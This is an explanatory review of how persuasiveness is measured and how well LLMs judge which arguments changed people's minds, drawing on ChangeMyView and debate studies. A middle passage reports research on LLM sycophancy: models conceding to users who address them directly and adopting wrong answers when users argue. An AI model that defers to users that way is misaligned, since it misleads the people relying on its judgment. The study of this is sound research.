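# LLMs and people as judges and writers of persuasive messages

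## How is the persuasiveness of a message measured?

Persuasion is the deliberate attempt to change what another person believes, feels or does by communicating with them. Communication researchers and psychologists have studied it for decades, mostly in advertising, politics and public health. People now use large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to write persuasive messages, from campaign appeals to vaccination reminders. Researchers also use LLMs to judge persuasive messages, since having a model score a thousand arguments costs far less than recruiting human readers. How well LLMs do either job depends on how persuasiveness is measured, and researchers use several measures that do not always give the same result.

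### One message, four scores

Take a short message about giving blood:

> Donated red cells keep for about six weeks, so blood given in an ordinary month is already on the shelf when a disaster happens. Blood given afterward often comes too late to help.

The message supports the claim that people should give blood regularly instead of waiting for an emergency. A researcher could score it in four ways, shown here with invented results.

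| Measure | What the researcher records | A possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude change | Agreement with the claim, from 0 to 100, before and after reading | Readers go from 40 to 52. A control group that read about something else goes from 40 to 43. The effect is 9 points. |
| Perceived persuasiveness | Readers' rating of the message, or their choice between it and a rival | An average of 3.8 out of 5; 60% prefer it to the rival |
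| Behaviour | Something readers do afterwards | 6 in 100 readers book an appointment, against 4 in 100 in the control group |
| Forum delta | Whether someone who posted the opposite opinion online marks the message as having changed their view | One delta |

*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, treats changes in opinion, compliance and scores on validated rating scales as evidence of persuasion, but distinguishes direct outcomes from proxies.

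When a study measures attitude change, a control group shows how much people's answers drift without persuasion. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), participants state their agreement with a proposition from 0 to 100, talk with a persuader, and answer again. The persuader argues for the proposition if the participant started at 50 or below, and against it otherwise. The score is the movement in the persuader's direction. Even without persuasion, low answers tend to drift up and high answers down, because some people who answered 20 on a whim will say 30 the next time. This scoring rule counts all of that drift as persuasion. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), an experiment on spoken conversations with LLMs, the control group's opinions before and after correlated at .94, so drift can explain little of what happened in the other groups.

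Some researchers don't measure attitudes before the message and instead ask people afterward whether their views changed. *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* (2026) compared an essay, a chatbot and a game that promoted sustainable habits, and asked participants how far their views had moved. None reported a decrease. That may be accurate, but before-and-after measurements usually show some decreases, if only from noise, and asking people whether they changed can lead them to say yes out of politeness. Self-reported change is closer to perceived persuasiveness than to attitude change.

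Perceived persuasiveness, which health researchers call perceived message effectiveness, is usually measured with a short questionnaire. *Tailored Cigarette Warning Messages* used three statements, including "This message makes smoking seem unpleasant to me", which participants scored from 1 to 5. The choice of statements affects the result. In *Development and validation of the Alcohol Message Perceived Effectiveness Scale*, Jongenelis, Drane and colleagues (2023) had 3,001 Australian drinkers rate messages about drinking less against six statements. The answers fell into two groups, one about the message's effect on the reader ("motivates me to reduce the amount of alcohol I drink") and the other about the text itself ("is easy to understand"). On average, drinkers gave ease of understanding 4.26 out of 5, but gave "makes me feel concerned about my drinking" only 2.86. The first group of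 answers modestly predicted who had followed the advice three weeks later. Adding the second group did not improve the prediction. A human or LLM judge who rewards clarity may therefore be scoring something that has little bearing on what readers do.

Behaviour is the hardest measure to dispute and the most expensive to collect. Changed quiz answers are a cheaper behavioural measure. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) used questions in physics, logic and probability, and scored persuaders by their success and by the shift in participants' confidence. Stated intentions are an intermediate measure, and estimates based on them have to be lowered because not everyone follows through. In *Using survey experiment pretesting to support future pandemic response*, Tappin and Hewitt (2024) relied on an estimate that 60% of people who newly favour a vaccine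 go on to get it, but they note that research in other settings puts the rate between 33% and 55%.

The delta comes from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and give a delta to replies that changed their view. A major strength of this measure is that no experimenter prompts it. However, the posters volunteered to hear objections, and a delta doesn't show how much their view changed. A reply without a delta may have shifted the poster's view slightly, or the poster may never have read it.

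### Perceived and actual persuasiveness

People's ratings of a message can differ from its effect on them. A regular blood donor might give the message above five out of five without changing their view at all, because they already agreed with it. Someone else might find it dull but remember the six weeks and book an appointment in March.

Perceived persuasiveness and stance change differ in studies of LLMs. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) measured both in conversations between people and a chatbot. Logical appeals by the chatbot had a 50% rate of stance change, but a 34% rate of perceived persuasiveness. Personal stories had the highest rate of perceived persuasiveness, at 50%. These figures are rough because they cover only the 73 participants who reported changing their opinion. In *I understand your perspective* (2026), crowdworkers consistently preferred arguments by LLMs to human-written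 comments that had changed somebody's opinion. That preference does not show whether the LLM arguments would have changed the same people's minds.

The broadest test predates LLMs. In 2018 the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe gathered 151 pairs of messages for which earlier studies had measured both perceived and actual persuasiveness. The message rated more persuasive also had the larger effect on attitudes, intentions or behaviour 58% of the time, which was not significantly different from chance. Across 35 studies, the average correlation between the two rankings was about zero (−.05).

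That result and an older one can both be true, though they seem to conflict. Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007), in *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, combined 40 results and found a correlation of .41 between perceived effectiveness and attitude, which they took as support for testing messages by rating. The correlation shows that people who rate a message highly tend to hold the attitude it promotes, but not that messages with high ratings have larger effects.

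O'Keefe (2024), in *Message-level Claims Require Message-level Data Analyses*, uses invented data on three stories and twelve readers to show that a correlation across readers can run opposite to the pattern across stories. Each reader has one score for absorption in the story and another for persuasion, and the two scores correlate at .90 across the twelve readers. Yet the average absorption scores for stories A, B and C are 71, 67 and 63, while the average persuasion scores are 63, 67 and 71, so the most absorbing story is the least persuasive. This happens because readers of the same story differ by 30 points or more, while the story averages differ by at most 8, so the correlation mostly reflects differences between readers. The same problem can arise with ratings of persuasiveness. A smoker who has already set a date to quit will probably praise an anti-smoking advert and then quit,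 whether or not the advert had any effect.

Later tests have produced more favourable results for ratings, but they mostly do not address O'Keefe's question. In *Examining the longitudinal relationship between perceived and actual message effectiveness*, Ma, Gottfredson and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 1,514 American adolescents to watch either adverts against vaping or control videos over three weeks. The adverts received higher ratings at the first visit and had made viewers less susceptible to vaping by the last. The ratings correctly favoured the adverts, but a professional campaign is easy to distinguish from control videos, and the experiment does not show that ratings could identify the best advert within the campaign. The alcohol study by Jongenelis and colleagues correlated individuals' scores, and O'Keefe cites it as an example of that mistake.

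The 58% probably somewhat understates the accuracy of ratings, because measures of actual effect are noisy too. Tappin and Hewitt's best guess, from a review of health messages tested in surveys, is that the average message moves opinion by 0.1 standard deviations and that most messages have true effects between 0.06 and 0.14. An experiment needs roughly 9,800 readers per message to tell apart two messages whose effects differ by 0.04 standard deviations (at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power). Most experiments are much smaller, so they will often rank two such messages in the wrong order, and a correct rating will then be counted as wrong.

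Attitudes and intentions are better substitutes for behaviour than ratings are for attitudes. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, O'Keefe's 2021 review of 317 studies, found that the relative effectiveness of messages was "strikingly similar" whether the outcome was attitudes, intentions or behaviour. Some of that similarity may come from comparing outcomes within the same study, where an unusually receptive group of readers would raise every measure. Still, when researchers can't measure behaviour, they have good grounds for comparing two messages by attitude change, and much weaker grounds for comparing them by ratings.

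### Three jobs for an LLM

Studies that use an LLM to assess persuasion give it one of three jobs, and the right yardstick depends on which.

A researcher can also use an LLM to rate the text, in which case the model is called an LLM judge. The researcher shows it the blood message and asks for a score from 1 to 5, or asks which of two messages is stronger. An LLM judge can also rate specific features of a message. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability*, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored each message from 0 to 2 on its appeals to reason (logos), emotion (pathos) and the credibility of the speaker or a source (ethos). Overall ratings are naturally compared with human ratings, but even a perfect match would tell us only about perceived persuasiveness.

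An LLM can also predict how someone else will react. For example, a researcher describes a retired nurse who agrees with the claim at 40 out of 100, and asks the LLM what she will answer after reading the message. Such predictions are judged against real readers' responses, and people's own predictions can be poor. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, tested campaign professionals and members of the public. The test covered 172 messages on 21 political issues, according to AlphaGalileo's news release, *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade*. Both groups did barely better than chance, and the professionals did no better than the public. People did better in *Politicizing mask-wearing*, in which 1,034 academics, practitioners and laypeople forecast the effects of seven messages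 about masks. Their forecasts correlated with the results, and the academics and practitioners beat the laypeople, but every group overestimated the effects.

Finally, an LLM can play the recipient, as a simulated participant. The researcher tells it that it *is* the retired nurse, asks how much it agrees with the claim, shows it the message and asks again. The change in its answer should match the change in real people like her. A set of simulated nurses should also disagree with one another about as much as real nurses do.

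A model's verdict on a message depends on the role the model is given. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) found that every model it tested was harder to persuade as a third-person observer of a ChangeMyView exchange than as the recipient.

### Kappa, rank correlation and Hedges' g

Three statistics carry most of the evidence on how LLMs and people compare.

**Cohen's kappa** measures agreement on labels, such as whether a reply earned a delta. Two judges who label at random will agree some of the time, and kappa subtracts that:

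κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose 50 of 100 replies earned a delta, and an LLM calls 70 of the 100 persuasive. It is right about 40 of the replies with deltas and 20 of those without, so observed agreement is 0.60. By chance, the LLM's label and the delta would both be positive in 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 of cases and both negative in 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, for an expected agreement of 0.50. Kappa is therefore (0.60 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.20. By a common convention, values up to 0.20 count as "slight" agreement. Kappa corrects for chance because raw agreement can be misleadingly high. If only 10 replies in 100 earned a delta, a model that called every reply unpersuasive would agree with the forum 90% of the time and have a kappa of 0.

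**Rank correlation** asks whether two judges put items in the same order. It runs from −1 (reversed) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). For *n* items without ties, Spearman's version is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n × (n² − 1))

Suppose people rank five messages 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and an LLM ranks the same messages 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Because ρ depends only on the order of the messages, an LLM that scores every message between 4.5 and 5 can still reach a perfect 1 if it ranks them as people do, even when people use the whole scale.

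**Hedges' g** expresses the gap between two group averages in standard deviations, which lets researchers combine experiments that used different scales:

g = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / pooled standard deviation × correction

The correction factor is about 1 − 3/(4N − 9), where N is the total number of people. Suppose 20 readers of an LLM's message end at an average agreement of 60 and 20 readers of a human's message end at 55, with a pooled standard deviation of 20. The uncorrected standardized gap is 5/20 = 0.25. The correction factor is 0.98, so g is about 0.245. With thousands of readers, the correction makes almost no difference.

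Putting results on one scale can obscure what the original studies measured. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined twelve effect sizes (g) from seven studies that compared LLMs with human persuaders. Where a study reported several outcomes, the meta-analysis used the one closest to real change. Even so, eight of the twelve effect sizes are based on agreement or policy support, one on intentions, one on compliance in a quiz, and two on perceived effectiveness. The paper's table lists the last two under "attitude", which overstates what they show, since O'Keefe found that the message rated more persuasive was actually more persuasive only 58% of the time.

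### Disagreement among human raters

All these comparisons treat human judgment as the reference, but people disagree a good deal about what is persuasive. In *Perceived effectiveness of text-based tobacco control messages among Chinese young people*, 147 participants picked the most effective of a set of warnings, and the most popular one, which listed several cancers, got only 29.9% of the votes.

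Ratings also vary widely between readers. *Developing health and environmental warning messages about red meat* reports an online experiment in which 1,199 American adults rated warnings on a five-point scale. The highest-rated health warning, about colon and rectal cancer, averaged 2.75, and the lowest, about type 2 diabetes, averaged 2.46. That gap of 0.29 points is small compared with the standard deviation of individual ratings, which was more than 1.2 for each warning. If one random reader rates each warning and scores are roughly bell-shaped, the cancer warning scores higher only about 57% of the time. If 100 readers rate each warning, its average is higher about 95% of the time, because individual differences largely cancel out and the random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of raters.

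An LLM that agrees poorly with one person's rating may therefore be no worse than another person would be, so it is fairer to compare it with the average rating of many people. Repeated answers from the same model are a poor substitute for a human panel, because averaging them removes the model's randomness but keeps any bias the answers share. A large human panel doesn't close the gap between ratings and the messages' actual effects either, since O'Keefe's 58% came from comparing the average ratings of groups of readers.

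## Can LLMs tell which arguments changed someone's mind?

The deltas on ChangeMyView let researchers test LLMs against posters' own statements that a reply changed their view, rather than against ratings. Identifying those replies is harder than it sounds. One poster argued that people should be free to drive at any speed as long as they aren't reckless. One reply listed three problems: nobody can say what counts as reckless, the roads are already unpredictable, and courts couldn't work out who was at fault in a crash. Another reply asked the poster to imagine a driver doing 35 in the same lane as someone who wants to do 65, and described how fast you close in on a slow car on the highway. Only the second reply earned a delta.

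*Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016) gives this exchange as an example. The researchers collected about 20,600 of the forum's threads from January 2013 to August 2015, and several later studies reuse this collection.

One of those studies, *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, published in August 2026 by Lin Chen, Yitong Chen and Yong Li, tested eight LLMs on 3,016 pairs of replies. One reply in each pair had earned a delta without further discussion, and the other was chosen at random from the replies in the same thread that had not earned one. The researchers told each model that it was the person who wrote the post, showed it one reply at a time, and asked for a true-or-false verdict on whether the reply had changed its view. A partial change counted, provided the original claim "no longer fully represents what you believe".

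### Slightly better than a coin toss

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 agreed most with the posters, with a kappa of 0.178. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, agreed least, with a kappa of 0.079. All eight models showed only "slight" agreement with the deltas.

Kappa is easy to translate into errors here because exactly half of the replies earned a delta. Suppose a model calls a share *p* of the replies persuasive. Its chance agreement with the deltas is 0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*), which is 0.5 whatever *p* is. If the model's error rate is *e*, its observed agreement is 1 − *e*, and so

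κ = (1 − *e* − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 1 − 2*e*

GPT-5.5 had the lowest error rate, 41.1%, which gives 1 − 2 × 0.411 = 0.178. GPT-4o-mini had the highest, 46.1%, which gives 0.078 (reported as 0.079, a rounding difference). GPT-5.5 was therefore right about 59% of the time and GPT-4o-mini about 54%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. With about 6,000 replies, even GPT-4o-mini's small advantage is unlikely to be luck.

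Randomness in the models' verdicts explains little of this. When Chen, Chen and Li ran the experiment three times, seven of the eight models mostly gave the same verdicts each time. The eighth, MiniMax-M2.5, gave the same verdict all three times for only 58.5% of replies.

LLMs may also have memorised the threads, which have been public for years, in which case their accuracy overstates their judgment. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) tested this on 1,600 exchanges, half of which had ended in a delta, after removing names and other identifying details. The LLM was right 53.6% of the time (a kappa of about 0.07). It correctly classified 69.4% of the exchanges without a delta, but only 37.9% of those with one. A model that remembered the outcomes should have done well on both, so this looks like a general tendency to answer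 "no change".

### Lenient and strict models

The eight models made similar numbers of errors but very different kinds. Chen, Chen and Li call a model "resistant" if it mostly errs by rejecting replies that earned a delta, and "receptive" if it mostly errs by accepting replies that didn't. GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5-72B and GLM-4.7 were resistant. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5-32B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite were receptive, and MiniMax-M2.5 was almost exactly balanced. The table shows acceptance rates calculated from the reported errors of three models.

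| Model | Accepted, of replies with a delta | Accepted, of replies without one | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 (most resistant) | 38% | 27% | 0.11 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 (balanced) | 57% | 44% | 0.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (most receptive) | 84% | 75% | 0.09 |

With balanced labels, kappa is a model's acceptance rate for replies that changed someone's mind minus its acceptance rate for replies that didn't. Gemini accepted most replies and GLM rejected most, but neither was much more likely to accept a reply that had worked than one that hadn't.

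The models agreed with one another more than with the posters. Kappa between pairs of models ranged from 0.190 to 0.548, and even the lowest pair, GLM and Gemini, agreed slightly more than GPT-5.5 did with the deltas. Their low kappa comes almost entirely from their different acceptance rates. GLM accepted about 32% of all replies and Gemini about 80%, and two judges with rates that far apart can't reach a kappa above roughly 0.22. A kappa of 0.190 implies that Gemini accepted about 97% of the replies that GLM accepted, so the two models seem to rank replies similarly but use different thresholds for accepting them.

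Chen, Chen and Li take the agreement among models as a sign that LLMs share a way of judging that people don't. That may be right, but their data can't show it, because the only human verdict on each reply is the poster's. Eight strangers wouldn't know the poster's reasons and doubts as well as the poster does, so they too might agree with one another more than with the poster. To find out whether only LLMs share this way of judging, researchers would need several people to judge the same replies.

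### Role-playing the poster and observing the exchange

Chen, Chen and Li also ran the experiment with a second prompt, nearly identical except that it told the model it was an impartial observer and asked whether the reply had changed the poster's view. All eight models became stricter, and each now made more errors by rejecting successful replies than by accepting unsuccessful ones.

Switching Gemini's role from poster to observer nearly reversed its errors. As the poster, it wrongly rejected 8.0% of all replies and wrongly accepted 37.6%. As an observer, it wrongly rejected 38.2% and wrongly accepted 8.6%. Its total error rate barely changed, from 45.6% to 46.8%, but it gave the same verdict in both roles for only 41% of replies. GLM, which was already strict, gave the same verdict for 90%.

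An LLM's estimate of how many people a message would win over can depend heavily on the role it is given. For the same set of replies, Gemini's estimate would be about 80% in one role and 20% in the other. The role may affect comparisons between messages less than absolute numbers, since the models ranked most combinations of persuasive strategies similarly in both roles.

Chen, Chen and Li attribute this difference to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whoever addresses it, whatever the merits. In their account, a model in the poster's role gives way because the argument challenges it directly, while a model in the observer's role isn't under that pressure. People tend to show the opposite pattern, thinking that persuasive messages influence others more than themselves.

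Other experiments support the idea that LLMs respond differently when they are addressed directly. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, asked eight LLMs multiple-choice questions on subjects such as medicine and logic. They then showed each model a competing answer from another LLM, either as a user's follow-up message or side by side with the model's own answer. In the side-by-side version, the model was asked to choose the more accurate one. The models adopted the competing answer more often when it came from a user. They also adopted it more often when the user gave detailed reasoning, even if the reasoning led to a wrong answer. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), seven models were on average 13.6% more sycophantic toward an opinion stated in the first person than toward one attributed to someone else.

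One detail in the ChangeMyView results fits this account. When the models became observers, acceptance fell by 23.5 to 26 percentage points for replies that used reasoning and by 14 to 20 points for replies that didn't. If reasoning makes a model more likely to concede to a user, as Kim and Khashabi found, then acceptance of replies with reasoning should fall further when nobody is addressing the model.

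But most replies on the forum fail, which also gives an observer a good reason to answer "no" that is unrelated to sycophancy. In the larger part of Tan and colleagues' collection, threads averaged about 60 comments, and posters who gave any deltas gave 1.5 on average, so at most about 1 comment in 40 earned a delta. The models were not told in their prompts that half of the replies in the experiment had earned one, so a model that correctly expected most forum replies to fail would score badly on the test.

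*Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* offers some evidence that such expectations matter. When the prompt named ChangeMyView and explained how deltas work, the LLM accepted 43% to 46% of successful replies, up from 38%, and 36% to 38% of unsuccessful ones, up from 31%. The added information made the model more lenient but no better at telling the two apart, and nobody challenged the model in either version.

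Sycophancy and expectations probably both contribute. Telling the models in both roles that half of the replies had succeeded would help separate the two causes. If observers then accepted as many replies as role-players, expectations would explain the difference, but sycophancy would be the better explanation if a large gap remained.

### Which cues people and LLMs respond to

To see what drove the verdicts, Chen, Chen and Li related features of the text to the deltas and, separately, to the models' answers in the poster's role. They report odds ratios. A ratio above 1 means replies with more of a feature had better odds of success, and a ratio below 1 means they had worse odds.

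| Feature of the reply | Posters | LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Greater length | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Links to other sites | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Content words that differ from the post's | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Assertive words such as "certainly" | 1.07 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| "We" and "our" | 1.03 (not significant) | 0.90 |
| Bullet points and numbered lists | 1.06 (just misses significance) | 1.05 |

Length was the strongest cue for both posters and LLMs, and both also favored replies with links. They disagreed most clearly about new content. Posters were more likely to give a delta to a reply that shared few content words with their post, whereas the LLMs preferred replies that shared many. Neither effect is likely to be due to chance.

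Tan and colleagues had found the same preference among posters ten years earlier. Winning replies shared fewer content words with the post but more function words, such as "the" and "of", and word overlap with the post predicted success better than anything else they tried. They used the same collection of threads, so their result is more a check on the method than an independent replication. Word overlap is also a crude measure of novelty, since a reply can put an old point in new words.

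The evidence that people respond to assertive wording and LLMs don't is weaker. The effect is significant for posters and not for LLMs, but the difference between them, judging by the reported significance levels, is only about one and a half standard errors, which chance could easily produce. Tan and colleagues also found that winning replies contained more hedges, such as "it could be the case", although longer replies contain more of most things.

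Formatting has nearly the same effect on posters (odds ratio 1.059) and LLMs (1.052), although the paper lists it among the features that matter only to LLMs. The effect is statistically significant for LLMs and just misses significance for posters because the LLM estimate is more precise. It pools the verdicts of eight models, so it rests on eight times as many verdicts as the posters gave.

Some of the paper's other contrasts concern the original post, and the study's design makes these hard to interpret. The LLMs were harder to persuade when the post was long (an odds ratio of 0.83, against 0.95 for posters) and easier to persuade when it often used words like "I" and "my" (1.16, against 0.99). But every post in the dataset appears equally often with a successful reply and an unsuccessful one, so long posts and posts that often use "I" make up the same share of the successes as of the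 failures. This pairing forces the human odds ratios close to 1, whether or not these features affect how easily posters are persuaded.

Tan and colleagues compared posts whose authors gave a delta with posts whose authors didn't, which avoids the problem. Authors who used "I" and "my" more were more likely to change their minds. The LLMs may therefore be right to respond to first-person wording as they do, although Chen, Chen and Li present this response as a departure from human behaviour.

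### Emotional appeals and credibility

The same study reports that LLMs give too little weight to emotional appeals (pathos) and too much to credibility (ethos). GPT-5.1 labelled each reply for these two appeals and for reasoning (logos). Its labels agreed with those of two human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other.

The evidence for pathos comes from replies that used nothing else. These earned a delta 41.67% of the time, while the LLMs accepted only 24.34% of them on average. However, they make up just 1.0% of the data, or about 60 replies (41.67% is exactly 25 out of 60). With so few replies, the true delta rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 54%. The LLMs' average falls a little below that range, but it depends on the same 60 replies, so the finding is suggestive at best. Comparing replies that used reasoning alone with replies that added emotion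 to reasoning would be a much better test of what emotion adds, because those two groups together make up two-thirds of the data.

Replies that combined ethos with the other two appeals made up about 15% of the total. They earned a delta 57% of the time, and the LLMs accepted 66% of them. Part of that nine-point gap comes from the LLMs being somewhat lenient in general, rather than from how they respond to credibility. By design, 50% of the replies in the dataset had earned deltas, while the LLMs accepted 50.1% of those that used reasoning alone and more of those that combined several appeals. Only 13 replies, about 0.2% of the total, used ethos alone, which is too few to show how credibility affects the LLMs' judgments. Posters gave deltas to 4 of the 13.

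In *Change My View?*, Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026) also used an LLM to label the strategies in the forum's replies, but with a finer set of ten. Replies that conceded a point or sought a compromise were the most likely to earn a delta, followed by those that showed empathy. Directly challenging the poster's assumptions or changing the subject lowered the chances. Neither emotional appeals nor appeals to credibility had a significant effect.

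The two studies define emotion differently, which may explain why that finding seems to conflict with the idea that posters respond to pathos. Freeborn and colleagues count empathy separately and put personal attacks and rhetorical questions in the emotional category, while Chen, Chen and Li count anything that evokes sympathy or identification as pathos. A reply that acknowledges why the poster feels strongly could therefore count as empathy in the first study and pathos in the second. None of the three classical appeals corresponds to concession, so the comparison between LLMs and posters omits the strategy that mattered most in Freeborn and colleagues' analysis.

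The subject of the argument made less difference than its style. Chen, Chen and Li sorted the posts into claims about facts, values and policies, and the LLMs' agreement with the posters was similarly poor for all three.

### How well do people do at the same task?

A kappa of 0.178 looks less poor when compared with how well people other than the poster do. Hidey and McKeown (2018), in *Persuasive Influence Detection*, showed crowdworkers 200 ChangeMyView threads, each with one successful and one unsuccessful challenger. The workers had to spend at least five minutes on each thread and justify every answer in at least 20 words. They judged whether the poster would find an argument convincing, and the majority vote of three workers was right 57.14% of the time. By the formula above, that is a kappa of 0.14, in the middle of the LLMs' range.

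The comparison is rough because the threads differ from those in the LLM study, and with about 400 arguments, the crowdworkers' accuracy could be off by five percentage points either way. The crowdworkers also had an advantage because they saw everything the challenger wrote in the exchange, not just the first reply. Still, these results don't suggest that ordinary readers are much better than LLMs at telling which arguments changed a stranger's mind.

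Hidey and McKeown also asked crowdworkers which of the two arguments had succeeded, and report that the workers were right 54.84% of the time. That figure is doubtful, because the paper's breakdown by topic implies an average of about 69%, and the few threads missing from the breakdown can't account for the difference. The breakdown for single arguments does match the reported total.

GPT-5.5, one of the stronger models of early 2026, was only about as good at spotting the winning argument as a rule that picks the longer reply. When Tan and colleagues paired successful first replies with unsuccessful ones on similar topics, that rule was right about 60% of the time. Measures of word overlap between reply and post raised this to about 65%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the LLMs' accuracy, because choosing between two replies is easier than judging one alone. If a model's underlying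 scores for the replies follow a bell curve, GPT-5.5's 59% on single replies corresponds to about 62% on pairs, or slightly more.

Older LLMs did even worse at forecasting. Freeborn and colleagues stopped each discussion partway through and asked two of Meta's 2024 Llama 3.1 models how likely the poster was to give a delta eventually. They scored the forecasts by the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a delta, 0 for none), so lower is better. Always answering 50% would score 0.25. The larger model scored 0.312 and the smaller 0.282. After the researchers rescaled the forecasts with a little data from the forum, both scored about 0.24, still slightly worse than a simple reference forecast.

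Professional experience doesn't necessarily help people either. Broockman and colleagues collected 22,763 predictions from 1,524 campaign practitioners, who could barely predict which political messages would work. The most experienced practitioners and those who considered themselves experts on an issue could barely predict this either. They were all predicting average effects on thousands of people. Averaging removes the quirks of any single reader, but the remaining differences between messages are often small.

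On another forecasting task, experts were better than the public at predicting which interventions would strengthen Americans' support for democracy (Chu, Voelkel and colleagues, 2024, *Academics Are More Specific, and Practitioners More Sensitive, in Forecasting Interventions*). Academics were better at spotting the interventions that would fail, and practitioners at spotting those that would work. How predictable persuasion is may depend on how much the options differ.

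### How much of the disagreement is noise?

Some deltas are misleading, and so are a larger number of missing deltas. A poster may not award a delta to a reply they half-accepted or never read. Chen, Chen and Li also counted only deltas that a first reply earned directly, so some of the "unsuccessful" replies in their data may have persuaded the poster later in the discussion. In discussions with at least ten challengers, Tan and colleagues found that the first two challengers were three times as likely to earn a delta as the tenth. A good argument may fail because someone else has already made it, and an LLM that sees only the post and one reply can't tell whether that happened.

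Wrong labels alone can't explain the LLMs' scores, though. Suppose one in five of the replies without a delta had changed the poster's mind. A perfect judge would then disagree with 10% of all the labels and still have a kappa of 0.8. A perfect judge would score as low as GPT-5.5's 0.178 only if 41% of the labels were wrong.

A more important limit is that even a correct label can be impossible to predict from the text. Whether someone changes their mind depends on how firmly they hold the view and what they have already heard. In a pilot test by Tan and colleagues, people read two original posts and guessed which poster would change their mind, and they were right only half the time. Chen, Chen and Li gave their models no information about the posters' backgrounds or values because the collection doesn't contain any.

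The text holds more information than the LLMs used. Hidey and McKeown trained a small neural network on about 19,500 exchanges from the forum. On the threads that the crowdworkers had judged, it judged 63% of single arguments correctly, for a kappa of 0.26. Some of its advantage probably came from learning patterns specific to that forum, since the LLMs were given no examples. Its score shows that a kappa of at least 0.26 was possible on those threads, but not how much higher a better judge could score. To find that out, researchers would need many people who hold the same opinion to read the same reply. If the reply changed the minds of 90% of them, a judge who called it unpersuasive would be plainly wrong. If it changed the minds of half, a judge who knew nothing more about the poster could only guess whether it had changed the poster's mind.

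## Do LLM ratings of arguments match the ratings people give?

LLM ratings match the average of many people's ratings of a text more closely than they match the deltas awarded on ChangeMyView. But people's ratings measure only perceived persuasiveness, which O'Keefe found to be a poor predictor of a message's actual effect.

### Debate votes and GPT-4

*Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test that used debates from debate.org, a website that has since closed. Two users argued for and against a proposition over several rounds. Other users voted on which side had made the more convincing arguments, and said which side they agreed with before and after the debate. They could also answer "tie", so random guessing would be right a third of the time.

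The researchers gave four LLMs three tasks: name the side that most voters found more convincing, predict a voter's pre-debate stance from details such as age, education and party, and predict the same voter's post-debate stance from those details and the debate itself. GPT-4 was the most accurate single model on all three.

| Task | GPT-4 | People | LLMs combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| More convincing side | 60.5% | 60.7% (individual voters) | 61.9% |
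| Stance before the debate | 42.8% | 39.3% (crowdworkers) | 45.9% |
| Stance after the debate | 44.4% | 39.9% (crowdworkers) | 46.9% |

On the first task, which covered 833 debates on politics, GPT-4 agreed with the majority about as often as a single voter did. GPT-3.5 was far behind at 42.7%, and Llama 2, at 24.9%, did worse than random guessing. The human figure may be somewhat too high. Rescala and colleagues describe it in one place as agreement with the other voters and in another as agreement with the overall majority. If the second description is right, each voter's own vote counts toward the majority, which raises the agreement rate when there are only about six votes per debate.

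A model can do well on the third task by guessing the voter's initial stance, without judging how persuasive the debate was. GPT-4 correctly predicted voters' initial stances 42.8% of the time without seeing the debate, and their final stances 44.4% of the time after seeing it. The difference is within the margin of error, so GPT-4 seems to have learned little from the debate about voters' final stances.

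The researchers combined the LLMs' answers using a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, trained on other voters' real answers. When predicting initial stances, most pairs of LLMs agreed little beyond chance (kappa below 0.2), so their mistakes partly cancelled out. The combined model clearly beat the crowdworkers, but it led GPT-4 by only two or three points, with a margin of error of about six. Some of that lead may also come from learning how often voters pick each answer, information the individual LLMs were not given.

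Voters' personal details contained much more information than the LLMs used. A conventional machine-learning model, trained on voters' demographics and their positions on issues such as gun rights, predicted their initial stances with 55.3% accuracy. Adding those positions to the prompts did not improve the LLMs' predictions.

### Fifteen raters for every speech

Votes for a winner don't measure how good either side was. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) used a richer collection of 631 opening speeches on 76 debate topics, with an average length of about 600 words. IBM researchers had gathered the speeches to evaluate Project Debater, a machine built to debate people. Expert debaters gave 152 of them, and the researchers transcribed the recordings. The other 479 came from six automated systems. Some combined arguments that people had written, while another used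 GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, to write the whole speech.

Fifteen experienced annotators read each speech and rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with the statement "This speech is a good opening speech to support the topic". Sternlicht and colleagues gave almost the same instructions to 23 LLMs, ranging from models with about a billion parameters to OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They then compared the LLMs with people in two ways.

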